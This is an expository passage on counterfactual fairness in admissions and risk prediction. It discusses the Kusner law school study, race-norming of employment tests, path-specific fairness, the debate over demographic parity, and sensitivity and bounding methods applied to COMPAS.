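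Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2024) illustrate the three steps with a simple law school model in *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness*. College GPA, LSAT score and first-year law grades each equal a constant, plus an effect of sex, plus the same unobserved amount, which Zuo and colleagues suggest could be the student's knowledge. Suppose that women average 3.2 in college and one woman has a 3.5. Her knowledge must then be 0.3, and had she been a man, her first-year law grades would have been 0.3 above the men's average. The arithmetic is simple because the model has no other source of variation, but this also means that two women with the same college GPA must have the same LSAT score, which is plainly untrue of real students.

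### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues applied their criterion to data from a Law School Admission Council survey, which Linda Wightman published in 1998. The survey covered 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They wanted to predict first-year average grades (FYA) from LSAT scores and college GPA without bias by race or sex. They believed that race and sex affected all three measures, which ruled out Level 1.

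For Level 2, they assumed that a student's knowledge, K, affects all three:

GPA = b₁ + w₁K + effects of race and sex + noise

LSAT = a count with average exp(b₂ + w₂K + effects of race and sex)

FYA = w₃K + effects of race and sex + noise

The LSAT equation uses a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. K has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whatever a student's race or sex. The researchers used a computer program to estimate the weights and each student's K, then predicted first-year grades from K alone. They called this predictor *Fair K*.

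For Level 3, *Counterfactual Fairness* uses race and sex to predict college GPA and LSAT scores, and keeps the errors. If the regression predicts an LSAT score of 150 for someone of a student's race and sex, and the student scores 156, the error is 6. The paper then predicts first-year grades from the two errors. It calls this predictor *Fair Add* because it assumes that the error is added to the effects of race and sex.

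They fitted the predictors to 80% of the students and tested them on the rest. The table gives the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual values.

| Predictor | Information used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, college GPA, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT and college GPA | 0.894 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
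| Fair Add | Errors from predicting LSAT and GPA | 0.918 |

The errors of the fair predictors are 5% to 6% larger than those of the full predictor, which Kusner and colleagues describe as a small loss of accuracy. The loss may not be small compared with how much the predictors can explain. Kusner and colleagues do not report the error from simply predicting the average grade for everyone. If that error were 0.95 (an invented figure), the full predictor would explain about 16% of the variation in grades and Fair K only about 4%.

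The Level 2 model also sets the standard deviation of the noise in first-year grades at 1. If the model were right, no predictor could have an error much below 1, but all four do. This part of the model does not match the data, unless the grades were on a different scale when the researchers fitted it.

The researchers next checked whether the full and unaware predictors were counterfactually fair. They could not observe the same students with another race, so they assumed the Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the data and used it to simulate students. They then changed the simulated students' race or sex and compared the predictions. The full predictor was unfair with respect to race but roughly fair with respect to sex, because sex had only a weak effect on GPA and LSAT scores in the fitted model. The unaware predictor showed the same pattern but was closer to fair.

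This check shows how the predictors behave if the Level 2 model is correct. Kusner and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their method was bound to do well on data from their own model. They replied that machine learning researchers normally test causal methods on simulations that satisfy the methods' assumptions. Such simulations are a reasonable way to find out whether an algorithm works with limited data, but they cannot show whether knowledge is independent of race among real law students.

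Researchers still use this example. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) estimated ability with the same Level 2 method and compared Black and white students. Its predictor had an error of 1.054, compared with 1.086 for Fair K, and an unfairness score of 0.009, compared with 0.088 for a rival method of similar accuracy. According to the paper, the predictor's guarantee of fairness depends on the causal model, and bias may persist if the estimated ability is still related to race. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applied a different kind of counterfactual to the law school data and found that the choice of counterfactual can change how a predictor is judged.

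### Knowledge as an assumption

The law school model has no arrow from later grades to earlier scores, so it avoids the mistake Hunter and Schmidt found in Darlington's argument.

Nobody measured knowledge directly, so the model still has to estimate it from three imperfect proxies: LSAT scores, college GPA and first-year law school grades, which students earned after the LSAT. First-year grades help set the weights when the analyst fits the model, but for a new applicant the school has only the LSAT score, college GPA, race and sex. The estimate, K, will reflect anything that makes the three measures correlate among students of the same race and sex, which could include fast reading or steady work habits as well as knowledge.

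Kusner and colleagues also assumed that knowledge is independent of race, which cannot be tested with the survey data. Their model gives race a separate direct effect on each of the three measures, so a version in which racial groups differ in knowledge would fit the data exactly as well, with different direct effects. They therefore assumed the bias account rather than inferring it from the data.

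"Counterfactual Fairness" acknowledges that assumptions about counterfactuals are generally impossible to disprove, even with experiments on every variable, and says we should treat the untestable parts of a model as conjectures.

If K means actual knowledge, the assumption that it is independent of race and sex is a factual claim that unequal schooling makes doubtful. A defender could instead define K as whatever part of students' performance is unrelated to race and sex. Its independence would then be true by definition, but "knowledge" would be a misleading name for it. Suppose a student, like most members of their group, attended a poor school and learned less there. That student has less knowledge than someone from a better school, but not necessarily a lower K.

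Admission adds a further difficulty because the survey included only law students. Even if knowledge were independent of race among applicants, it might not be among admitted students. In the bias account, members of group 0 are more able than members of group 1 with the same score, so a school with one cutoff for everyone would tend to admit abler students from group 0. Many law schools considered race in admissions at the time, which could have reduced or reversed this difference.

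### The same fair score under both accounts

The college in the linear example can apply counterfactual fairness without choosing between the two accounts. In the ability account, group affects ability, so a fair predictor cannot use ability unadjusted. It can use the part of ability that is unrelated to group, along with the error in the score. For the applicant from group 0 who scored 600, these again add up to 132 points. Had the applicant belonged to group 1, the score would again have been 664. In both accounts, the fair predictor is the score minus its group average, because the criterion removes every effect of group, whether through ability or through bias.

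This is useful to a college that wants to remove the effects of group but cannot find out how they arose. But the fair score means different things in the two accounts. In the bias account, subtracting the group average corrects a fault in the test, and equally able applicants have the same fair score on average. In the ability account, equally able applicants from the two groups already had the same average score, so the subtraction puts those from group 0 ahead by 64 points, which compensates them for whatever made the groups' abilities differ.

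*Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* (2019) treats counterfactual fairness as a criterion for affirmative action. It gives the example of a woman with a high test score who would have scored higher had she been a man. An affirmative action policy, as the paper defines it, gives her the decision she would have received with that higher score.

In this linear model, the fair scores have the same distribution in both groups, so they also satisfy demographic parity. Researchers dispute how far the two criteria coincide in general.

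### Within-group scoring of employment tests

The United States Employment Service once gave job seekers scores much like these through within-group scoring, or race-norming, which it began in 1981. *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, part of a 1989 National Academies review, describes how the service combined each person's results on its General Aptitude Test Battery into a score for a family of similar jobs. The service then converted that score to a percentile among a sample of workers from the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or other) and referred people to employers in order of percentile. For one family of jobs, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a 70, and employers saw only that number.

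If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each group, ranking people by percentile within their group gives the same order as ranking them by score minus group average, or by score after adding the full gap (64 points in the linear example) to every score in group 0. A counterfactually fair ranking in that example is therefore a form of within-group scoring.

The committee that wrote the review wanted score adjustments to continue because it was concerned about prediction errors, not because it thought race had caused the gap. In a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters, half of the Black carpenters whom supervisors rated as good had failed the test, compared with 15% of the good white carpenters. The disparity reversed when the committee started from the test results. Among carpenters who failed, 50% of the white ones and 25% of the Black ones were good at the job. Darlington's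 product definition and Cleary's definition conflict in the same way. The carpenter sample was small, and only 16 of the Black carpenters had good ratings.

The committee also considered a smaller adjustment, which adds

(1 − r²) × m

to each minority applicant's score. Here m is the gap between the groups' average scores and r is the correlation between scores and job performance. If the gap is one standard deviation and r is 0.3, the adjustment is 0.91 standard deviations, so it differs little from adding the whole gap. If r were 0.9, it would be only 0.19. This adjustment compensates for inaccurate prediction, and it disappears when the test is perfect. Within-group scoring adds the whole gap however accurate the test is, and so does the counterfactually fair score.

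The National Academies committee estimated the effects for a case in which 30% of applicants belonged to a minority that averaged 0.9 standard deviations lower on the test. If the service referred the top 20% of majority applicants by raw score, it would refer only about 4% of minority applicants. Within-group scoring would raise this to 20% and lower the correlation between scores and job performance from 0.22 to 0.20. The committee thought the gain in performance from raw scores could not justify such a large effect on minority applicants.

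Congress disagreed with the remedy and in 1991 prohibited any adjustment of employment test results by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The provision is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. The Wisconsin Attorney General's *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992) reviewed the provision's history and concluded that it was aimed at race-norming.

The provision makes no exception for adjustments based on a causal model. An American employer who subtracted the average score of each applicant's racial group from the applicant's own score would appear to break the law, even if the purpose was counterfactual fairness. The provision does not cover college admissions, but the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against considering race in admissions creates a similar obstacle.

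### Fair and unfair paths

Many people would object to removing every effect of group. An engineering college needs students who know algebra, so it might accept a score gap that reflects a real gap in algebra but reject one that comes from biased questions. Path-specific fairness allows for this distinction because it rules out only the effects of group that reach a decision through causal paths judged unfair.

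In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) define discrimination as an effect of group along such unfair paths. They quote a 1996 American court opinion on employment discrimination, in which the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and "everything else had been the same". For a woman applying for a job, they would change her sex where it directly affects the employer's decision and leave her qualifications as they are. Which paths count as unfair depends on the job. A fitness test that more men than women pass may be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting.

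*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows that path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness if every path from group to the decision counts as unfair.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, remove only the unfair effects by correcting the variables that those effects have changed. They first work out each person's error terms, as in abduction, and then recalculate the person's record with group set to a baseline value along the unfair arrows only. If an applicant scored 20 points lower on the test because of an unfair effect of group, the method restores those points and keeps the rest of the information in the score. Chiappa and Gillam contrast this with Nabi and Shpitser's method, which averages over every variable on an unfair path and so would ignore each applicant's score on a biased admission test.

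The correction is easy to apply to the linear example if the college knows the size of the unfair effect. Suppose the college allows the path A → θ → R, through ability, forbids the direct arrow A → R, and uses group 1 as the baseline. The table shows the corrected score of the applicant from group 0 who scored 600, under four accounts that fit the records equally well.

| Score gap from ability | Score gap from direct effect | Corrected score |
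|---|---|---|
| 96 points | −32 points | 568 |
| 64 | 0 | 600 |
| 32 | 32 | 632 |
| 0 | 64 | 664 |

The second row shows the ability account and the last row shows the bias account. An applicant from group 1 with a 600 keeps that score in every row. The applicant from group 0 could therefore rank below, level with or above the applicant from group 1, depending on the roles of ability and bias, which can't be distinguished from records of group, score and GPA. Counterfactual fairness avoided this problem only by treating both paths as unfair.

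Even in the ability account, the college could not use group membership, as Kelley's formula does, to improve its estimate of ability. That would create a direct path from group to the forecast, which the college has forbidden.

The same difficulty arises with the resolving variables of Kilbertus and colleagues, which are variables that group affects in a way we accept. If the college treats ability as resolving, it must remove any effect of group on the score that does not pass through ability, but no college has a record of an applicant's ability. At Berkeley, by contrast, the resolving variable was each applicant's choice of department, which the university knew.

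A college could instead choose a variable it has on file, such as how many algebra courses an applicant took. Suppose differences in courses account for 24 of the 64 points between the groups. If the college accepts those 24 points and corrects the other 40, the applicant from group 0 has a corrected score of 640. The estimate of 24 points would be too high if abler pupils tend to take more algebra, because some of the apparent effect of the courses would come from ability. The college would also have to defend its choice of variable. Kusner and colleagues accept the effect of department choice at Berkeley on the ground that applicants controlled it, but a pupil whose school offered no advanced algebra could not choose to take it.

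Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a more permissive approach, which allows every effect of group except those that pass through particular features, such as a person's name or home language. These features are proxies for group, and changing them is often easier to imagine than changing someone's race. If a feature adds a fixed amount to the score, an analyst can remove its influence by subtracting that amount.

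The amount restored has to be the effect of the feature itself. Suppose applicants who speak another language at home average 50 points less on a mathematics test. Reading the questions in English accounts for only 20 of those points, and weaker schools account for the other 30. Restoring all 50 points would also compensate applicants for their schooling, which the college may not have intended. Kilbertus and colleagues warn that an average difference between people with and without a feature is generally not the feature's effect. An experiment could estimate the 20 points, for example by giving a random half of these applicants the questions in their first language.

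Such an experiment measures one path, but the college would have to know the total of all the direct effects to allow only the effects that run through ability. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) suggests estimating fair hidden variables from recorded variables known to be fair, then basing predictions on the estimates. For ability, this would require a measure that the college already knows is unbiased, like the anchor questions that test makers need.

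Nabi and Shpitser conclude that nobody can remove an unfair effect without further assumptions when the records and the causal assumptions do not determine its size. In fields such as predicting whether offenders will commit new crimes, they would rather wait for a better method than use a faulty correction that preserves discrimination. But colleges have to admit a class every year, so a college that wants to allow the path through ability must assume how much of the gap is bias. Using the raw scores assumes that none of it is.

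## Objections to causal fairness criteria and the replies to them

Critics of counterfactual fairness argue that it requires nothing new, that it leads to worse admissions decisions, that nobody can check the causal models behind it, and that imagining an applicant in another group is the wrong place to start. The linear example gives the first criticism some support, because the fair scores have the same distribution in both groups, which is all that demographic parity requires.

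### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are equivalent in general. In the causal models researchers use, background variables are independent of group. A counterfactually fair forecast depends on those variables in the same way for every group, so its distribution must be the same in every group.

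They also argue the converse, that any forecast satisfying demographic parity is counterfactually fair under a trivial causal model. If the forecast itself is treated as the background variable, that variable is independent of group, and a predictor that simply repeats it would not change if the applicant changed groups.

The trivial model seems to make fairness too easy to satisfy. Suppose a college admits the top-scoring 20% of group 1 and a random 20% of group 0. This policy satisfies parity and would count as fair under the trivial model, which treats a high score and a lucky draw as the same background variable. But on any realistic account of test scores, a strong applicant from group 0 would have had a much better chance in group 1. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they assume the freedom to choose the causal model, which a college that has already settled on one does not have.

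Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that neither counterfactual fairness nor demographic parity implies the other. A forecast can be counterfactually fair without parity if it uses something that helps to determine group. Suppose the groups are defined by home language, and a family's region affects both its language and the quality of the local schools. The college predicts a GPA of 3.2 for applicants from the capital and 2.8 for everyone else. Changing an applicant's language in the model would not change the family's region, so the forecast would stay the same. But if 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in the capital, the average forecast is 3.12 in group 1 and 2.88 in group 0. The college could decide to protect region as well as language, but Silva says counterfactual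 fairness has never required this.

A forecast can also satisfy parity without being counterfactually fair. In the linear example, an applicant from group 0 scored 600, which is 132 points above the group's average. Subtracting the group average gives a fair score only if the applicant would have scored 664 in group 1, also 132 points above average. Suppose instead that the scores a person would get in the two groups have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because persistence matters more for pupils whose teachers underestimate them. The applicant's expected score in group 1 is then 598. The records would look the same in either case, and no experiment could measure this correlation, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

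Some researchers openly state the assumption they need. In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study repeated decisions, such as which patients should get a call from a counsellor. They assume that a person would have the same rank within whichever group they belonged to, which lets them work out counterfactual values from those ranks.

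Rosenblatt and Witter are therefore right about a common kind of model, in which background variables are independent of group and people keep their rank. A college that accepts such a model can simply rank applicants within their groups. Silva is right that the equivalence depends on causal assumptions. The equivalence also has no simple extension to path-specific fairness, which permits some effects of group.

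The two sides also disagree about the law school data. Rosenblatt and Witter compared the original methods with two simple ones, which convert each student's position within their own group (one of four combinations of race and sex) to the same position among all students.

| Method | Error in predicting first-year grades | Similar distribution in all four groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with all variables | 0.881 | No |
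| Level 3 (error terms) | 0.908 | No |
| Within-group position, assuming normal distributions | 0.919 | Yes |
| Within-group position, any distribution | 0.921 | Yes |
| Level 2 (estimated knowledge) | 0.936 | Yes |

Rosenblatt and Witter write that the simple methods outperformed all the existing ones in both accuracy and fairness, but Level 3 had a smaller error than the simple methods, although it failed their parity test. Silva attributes such failures to fitted causal models that may be wrong, not to the definition.

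Rosenblatt and Witter also think a fair method should keep the members of each group in the same order as the unfair forecast does. Among 40 Black men in the data, the original methods changed that order drastically. Silva answers that the methods use different information about students whose grades are hard to predict, so the rankings should differ. When Silva repeated the exercise, the order from the full regression poorly matched the order of the students' actual grades, so that order is a weak standard.

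### Policies that are worse for everyone

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) judges causal fairness criteria by their results. It considers a college with a limited number of places, and people who want it to produce more graduates, admit more students from a disadvantaged group, or both. The main theorem is that, for almost every possible population of applicants, the college could replace any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness (including counterfactual fairness) with one that all of these people would prefer.

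"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. Exceptions exist, but only by coincidence, as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 could be exactly 0.5.

The theorem also covers criteria based on how applicants would turn out. One of them, *counterfactual equalised odds*, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, as in Cole's model, and also among those who would not. The best policies all set a cutoff for each group, and they could meet both requirements only by coincidence. Once the college chooses one group's cutoff, the first requirement determines the other group's, and the number of places then determines both. This leaves the college nothing to adjust to meet the second requirement.

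The researchers illustrated the theorem with 100,000 simulated applicants. Members of the disadvantaged group had fewer educational opportunities, which lowered their average preparation and test scores. The college saw only race and score. It valued admitting someone from the disadvantaged group as much as an extra 25 percentage points in the chance of graduating, so it ranked an applicant from that group with a 60% chance equally with another applicant with an 85% chance. The researchers calculated the best policy under each causal criterion. In every case, another policy would have both produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group.

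Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy was a lottery. Suppose applicants from group 1 who score 700 have the highest chance of admission, 90%. Had they belonged to group 0, they might have had any score, and the criterion requires that their average chance would still have been 90%. Since nobody's chance is above 90%, the average can be 90% only if everyone in group 0 has exactly that chance. Applicants from group 1 with low scores would then have had a 90% chance in group 0, so they must have it in group 1 too. The college therefore has to give everyone the same chance, set by the number of places.

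A small invented example shows the cost. Suppose 400 applicants compete for 200 places:

| Group and score | Applicants | Chance of graduating | Admitted by lottery | Admitted by the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, 700 | 120 | 90% | 60 | 90 |
| Group 1, 500 | 80 | 50% | 40 | 0 |
| Group 0, 700 | 80 | 80% | 40 | 80 |
| Group 0, 500 | 120 | 40% | 60 | 30 |

The lottery admits 100 members of group 0 and produces 130 graduates on average, while the alternative admits 110 and produces 157.

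The result depends on how group membership affects scores. If changing groups would shift everyone's score by the same amount, as in the linear example, a college can satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting the cutoff 64 points lower for group 0. This policy is not obviously wasteful, since a college would choose the same cutoffs if it counted each member of group 0 as worth an extra 0.48 standard deviations of GPA. The theorem's conditions exclude such exact shifts, which the researchers consider unrealistic. Their view is reasonable, since race probably affects different people's scores by different amounts.

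They recommend that institutions state how much they value diversity and then choose the policy with the best expected results. This is close to Darlington's 1971 proposal. The 0.48 in the linear example is a value of Darlington's bonus, k.

#### What the theorem assumes about values

The theorem applies to people who may disagree about how much diversity matters but who agree on how to rank applicants from the same group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all. In the admissions example, nobody wants fewer students from the disadvantaged group, and nobody cares about fairness to individuals except through its effect on graduation and diversity. Someone who believes that a college wrongs an applicant by rejecting them because of the effects of race could accept fewer graduates to avoid that wrong. This position is coherent but harder to hold when the result is a lottery, which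 gives a well-prepared applicant from a poor school no better chance than anyone else.

Silva replies instead that counterfactual fairness only selects the information that may go into a prediction. The college can combine the predictions with other aims, such as a minimum number of students from a particular background. In Silva's view, anyone who expects the criterion to secure the best trade-offs by itself has misunderstood it. This is a reasonable description of the criterion's original purpose. But the theorem is about decisions, and a college that adjusts fair predictions to admit more of one group may no longer make counterfactually fair decisions. The reply therefore defends the criterion only as one step in an admissions process.

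Silva also takes seriously the worry that a fair forecast could harm the people it is meant to help. A student who faced obstacles before college may face them in college too, and may fail if admitted on a forecast that ignores them. Silva replies that colleges should share the burden of failure, for example by making it easy to transfer to a more suitable programme, instead of rejecting applicants for their own good. That would help, but only if the college has money and places to spare.

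### Models that nobody can check

People who accept the goal of counterfactual fairness still need a causal model to apply it, and the model may be wrong in ways that the records do not reveal. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic give the example, which Silva discusses, of a disability that halves the time a person can study. People with this disability who still manage to apply to law school are probably exceptional, but a model that compares them only with each other would treat a typical applicant from this group as average.

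Silva replies that the analyst can assume that the disability never raises a score. Without the disability, a disabled applicant would then have done at least as well as a non-disabled applicant with the same score, and can receive at least as high a forecast. This solves the problem in the example, but the assumption comes from knowledge of the disability, not from the admissions records.

#### Testing how much an error would matter

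Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a way to measure how much unmeasured confounding could undermine counterfactual fairness. They start with a model of the law school data in which race affects college GPA and LSAT scores, and GPA also affects LSAT scores. The usual method assumes that the error terms for GPA and LSAT scores are independent, but an unmeasured confounder, such as family wealth, could raise both GPA and LSAT scores and so make the error terms correlated.

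A simpler model shows how this can make a forecast unfair. Suppose race affects LSAT scores only through GPA. A regression shows 10 more LSAT points for each grade point, but 4 of those points are due to family wealth and only 6 to GPA itself. If a student would have had a GPA 0.5 higher in another group, their LSAT score would have been 3 points higher, but the regression predicts an increase of 5. The supposedly fair part of the score, what remains after subtracting the regression's prediction, would therefore have been 2 points lower in the other group.

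Kilbertus and colleagues' procedure works like this:

1. The analyst builds a fair predictor on the assumption that there is no hidden confounder.
2. The analyst sets a limit on how strongly the error terms might be correlated, such as 0.3.
3. A computer searches the correlations within that limit for the one that would make the predictions change most when group changes.
4. The analyst repeats the search with other limits and asks experts which of them are plausible.

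The analyst can also start from an unacceptable amount of unfairness and find the smallest correlation that could produce it. Kilbertus and colleagues report that even with strong confounding, predictors built to be counterfactually fair lost less of their fairness than predictors that used all the variables, or all except the protected ones. This is some reassurance for a college whose causal graph has the right arrows and omits only a common cause, but the procedure does not test whether the arrows are right.

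#### Bounds instead of a single answer

Another response is to report the range of answers that the data allow. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, start with a causal graph, sample thousands of models that fit both the graph and the data, and calculate the unfairness in each. They report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Including the most extreme models would widen that range.

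They applied this to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The table shows how women's chance of a high score would have changed if they had been men.

| Women's records | Change in the chance of a high score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Up to two prior offences, charged with a misdemeanour | +8 to +47 |
| Up to two prior offences, charged with a felony | −6 to +31 |
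| More than two prior offences, charged with a misdemeanour | −36 to +7 |
| More than two prior offences, charged with a felony | −41 to −2 |

Each range is about 40 points wide. Two of the four include zero, so for those two groups of women, the data do not show whether being a man would have raised or lowered the chance.

The results for race look much more precise. African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score, and Rho and colleagues attribute 23 to 28 points to hidden common causes of race and the score, such as where people live. Their graph has no causal path from race to the score, so they find no effect of race itself, and COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race. An algorithm produced a set of possible graphs from the data, and the researchers narrowed it down using background knowledge. If race affects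 how often the police arrest someone, and so their number of prior offences, the graph is wrong and the narrow range is misleading. Rho and colleagues consider the 25-point gap unfair, which suggests that satisfying the criterion is little evidence that COMPAS is fair.

#### Averaging over possible graphs

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) try to account for uncertainty about the causal graph itself. They resample the data many times, use an algorithm to find plausible graphs for each sample, and check a predictor's fairness under every graph. An analyst can rule out some arrows in advance, such as an arrow from criminal record to race.

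The researchers trained three models on the COMPAS records to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, without using race as an input. With the restrictions on arrows, 100 resamples produced 352 graphs. The researchers then took the white defendants each model predicted would not reoffend and calculated how many of these predictions would have changed if the defendants had been African-American.

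| Model | Average share of predictions that change | Range across graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42% | 42% to 42% |
| Gradient boosting | 29% | 29% to 29% |
| Logistic regression | 27% | 25% to 29% |

These ranges are narrow, but they reflect only the differences among the graphs the algorithm found. The method assumes no hidden variables, so if race and criminal record are correlated, one must affect the other or they must share a recorded cause. Rho and colleagues allow hidden common causes and attribute the racial gap to them. The studies examine different predictors, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they show that the results depend heavily on the assumption about hidden variables, and neither set of ranges includes the uncertainty about that assumption.

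An experiment with known causes also shows that an incorrect causal graph can hide unfair effects. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) simulated loan applications in which gender directly affected the outcome. With the correct graph, they found that forbidden effects of gender changed 43% of a model's decisions. When they left out the arrow from gender to the outcome, the estimate fell to 1.2%, with a range of 0.8% to 1.8%. An auditor who saw only the second estimate would confidently but wrongly conclude that these effects changed few decisions.

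Bounds are still better than a single figure reported without its assumptions. In the linear example, a college could report the corrected score of the applicant from group 0 as 568–664, which covers all four accounts of the gap. If reviewers had good evidence that the test did not favour group 0, the range would narrow to 600–664. The college would still have to choose a number, but it would know which evidence would narrow the range.

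### Holding group fixed

Many of these difficulties arise because nobody knows what an applicant's record would have been in another group, and some critics doubt that the question makes sense for race. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes keeping each person's group fixed and asking which different starting conditions would have led that person to a particular result, such as an offer of a place.

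The calculation uses *backtracking counterfactuals*, which change the background variables but keep every equation in the causal model unchanged. The analyst decides which features a person could have changed and which of those count as opportunities. A computer then draws many alternative values of the background variables for that person, works out the result of each, and keeps those that lead to the result being studied. The predictor is fair if people in different groups have the same opportunities to get each result.

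In the paper's hiring example, an employer makes an offer to everyone in the majority group but only to qualified applicants from the minority. Qualifications therefore affect the decision only for minority applicants, and this difference shows the discrimination without requiring us to imagine anyone in a different group.

The method can also measure how much effort an applicant would need to get a different result. Suppose an applicant needs 40 more points for admission. An hour of extra lessons adds 4 points at a good school and 2 at a poor one, so the applicant would need 10 hours at the good school or 20 at the poor one. If most members of group 0 attend poor schools, they will generally need more effort to reach the cutoff. A college could respond by paying for lessons.

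The researchers tried the approach on 5,000 students from the law school data. They compared a predictor that used all the variables, one that left out race and sex, one that was counterfactually fair in the original sense, and one that made random predictions. When they counted the LSAT score as part of a student's opportunities, none of the four passed, including the random one. This is because LSAT scores differ between racial groups, and would still differ between them if a school admitted students by lottery.

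This is almost the reverse of the admissions simulation, in which counterfactual fairness allowed only a lottery. A school cannot meet the new criterion by changing its predictor, so it would have to change whatever made the scores unequal. Someone who thinks the difference in LSAT scores is acceptable can leave the scores out of the set of opportunities, but doing so is a moral decision.

Holding group fixed answers the objection that nobody can say what changing a person's race would involve. It still requires a causal model of how starting conditions lead to scores and grades. And an applicant who asks "Would you have admitted me if I were white?" learns only how much more they would have had to study, which does not answer their question.

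### When Darlington's third definition has a causal justification

Silva showed that counterfactual fairness has no general equivalent among the group criteria. But it can match one of them if the analyst knows how the records came to be misleading. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, worked out three cases:

- If group affects how the outcome is measured, counterfactual fairness matches demographic parity.
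- If people enter the records depending on their group and *outcome*, it matches equalised odds, the counterpart of Darlington's third definition (the product definition).
- If people enter the records depending on their group and the *predictors*, such as test scores, it matches calibration, the counterpart of Cleary's definition.

An example with 100 students in each group shows why. In both groups, 50 students score 600, and 40 of them deserve high grades. The other 50 score 500, and 20 of them deserve high grades. Group has no effect on scores, so a forecast based only on the score is counterfactually fair. Now suppose that one of three things happens to group 0:

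- *Measurement error:* instructors wrongly give low grades to a quarter of the students who deserve high ones.
- *Selection on grades:* half of the students with low grades leave before researchers collect their data.
- *Selection on scores:* the college admits only half of the applicants who score 500.

Each cell of the table gives the figure for group 1, then the figure for group 0.

| | Share who score 600 | Share with high grades, among those who score 600 | Share who score 600, among those with low grades |
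|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | **50%, 50%** | 80%, 60% | 25%, 36% |
| Selection on grades | 50%, 56% | 80%, 89% | **25%, 25%** |
| Selection on scores | 50%, 67% | **80%, 80%** | 25%, 40% |

The columns show whether the groups are equal under demographic parity, Cleary's definition and the product definition. In each row, the groups are equal under only one of the three, although the forecast is the same and equally fair in every row.

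When students leave because of low grades, Cleary's check is misleading. The test appears to underpredict the grades of group 0 because some of the students with low grades are missing. The product definition still gives the right answer, because students with low grades are equally likely to leave whatever their scores, so the mix of scores among those who stay does not change. This reasoning does not require grades to cause earlier scores, so Hunter and Schmidt's objection to Darlington does not apply.

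Anthis and Veitch also use such cases to answer the objection that fairness reduces accuracy. Among all 200 students, with the grades they deserve, adding group does not improve the forecast, and the fair forecast is the most accurate. Adding group would appear to improve the forecast if grades were measured with error or students were selected by their grades.

Something like selection on grades could happen when an employer checks a hiring test on its current staff after dismissing poor performers at different rates in different groups, or when a study includes only graduates. Selection on scores, which Cleary's definition matches, is more common in admissions because colleges usually select applicants before they have any college grades. If a college selects on scores and some students later drop out, a fair forecast may satisfy neither definition.

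The justification also requires that the groups not differ in ability or in anything else that affects both scores and grades. In the ability account of the linear example, the groups differ in ability, so an unbiased test fails the product definition and a biased test can satisfy it.

If a college finds that two groups of students with the same grades have equal average test scores, it cannot conclude from this alone that the test is fair. It would need to know who is missing from its records and why, and have independent evidence about whether the groups differ in ability.
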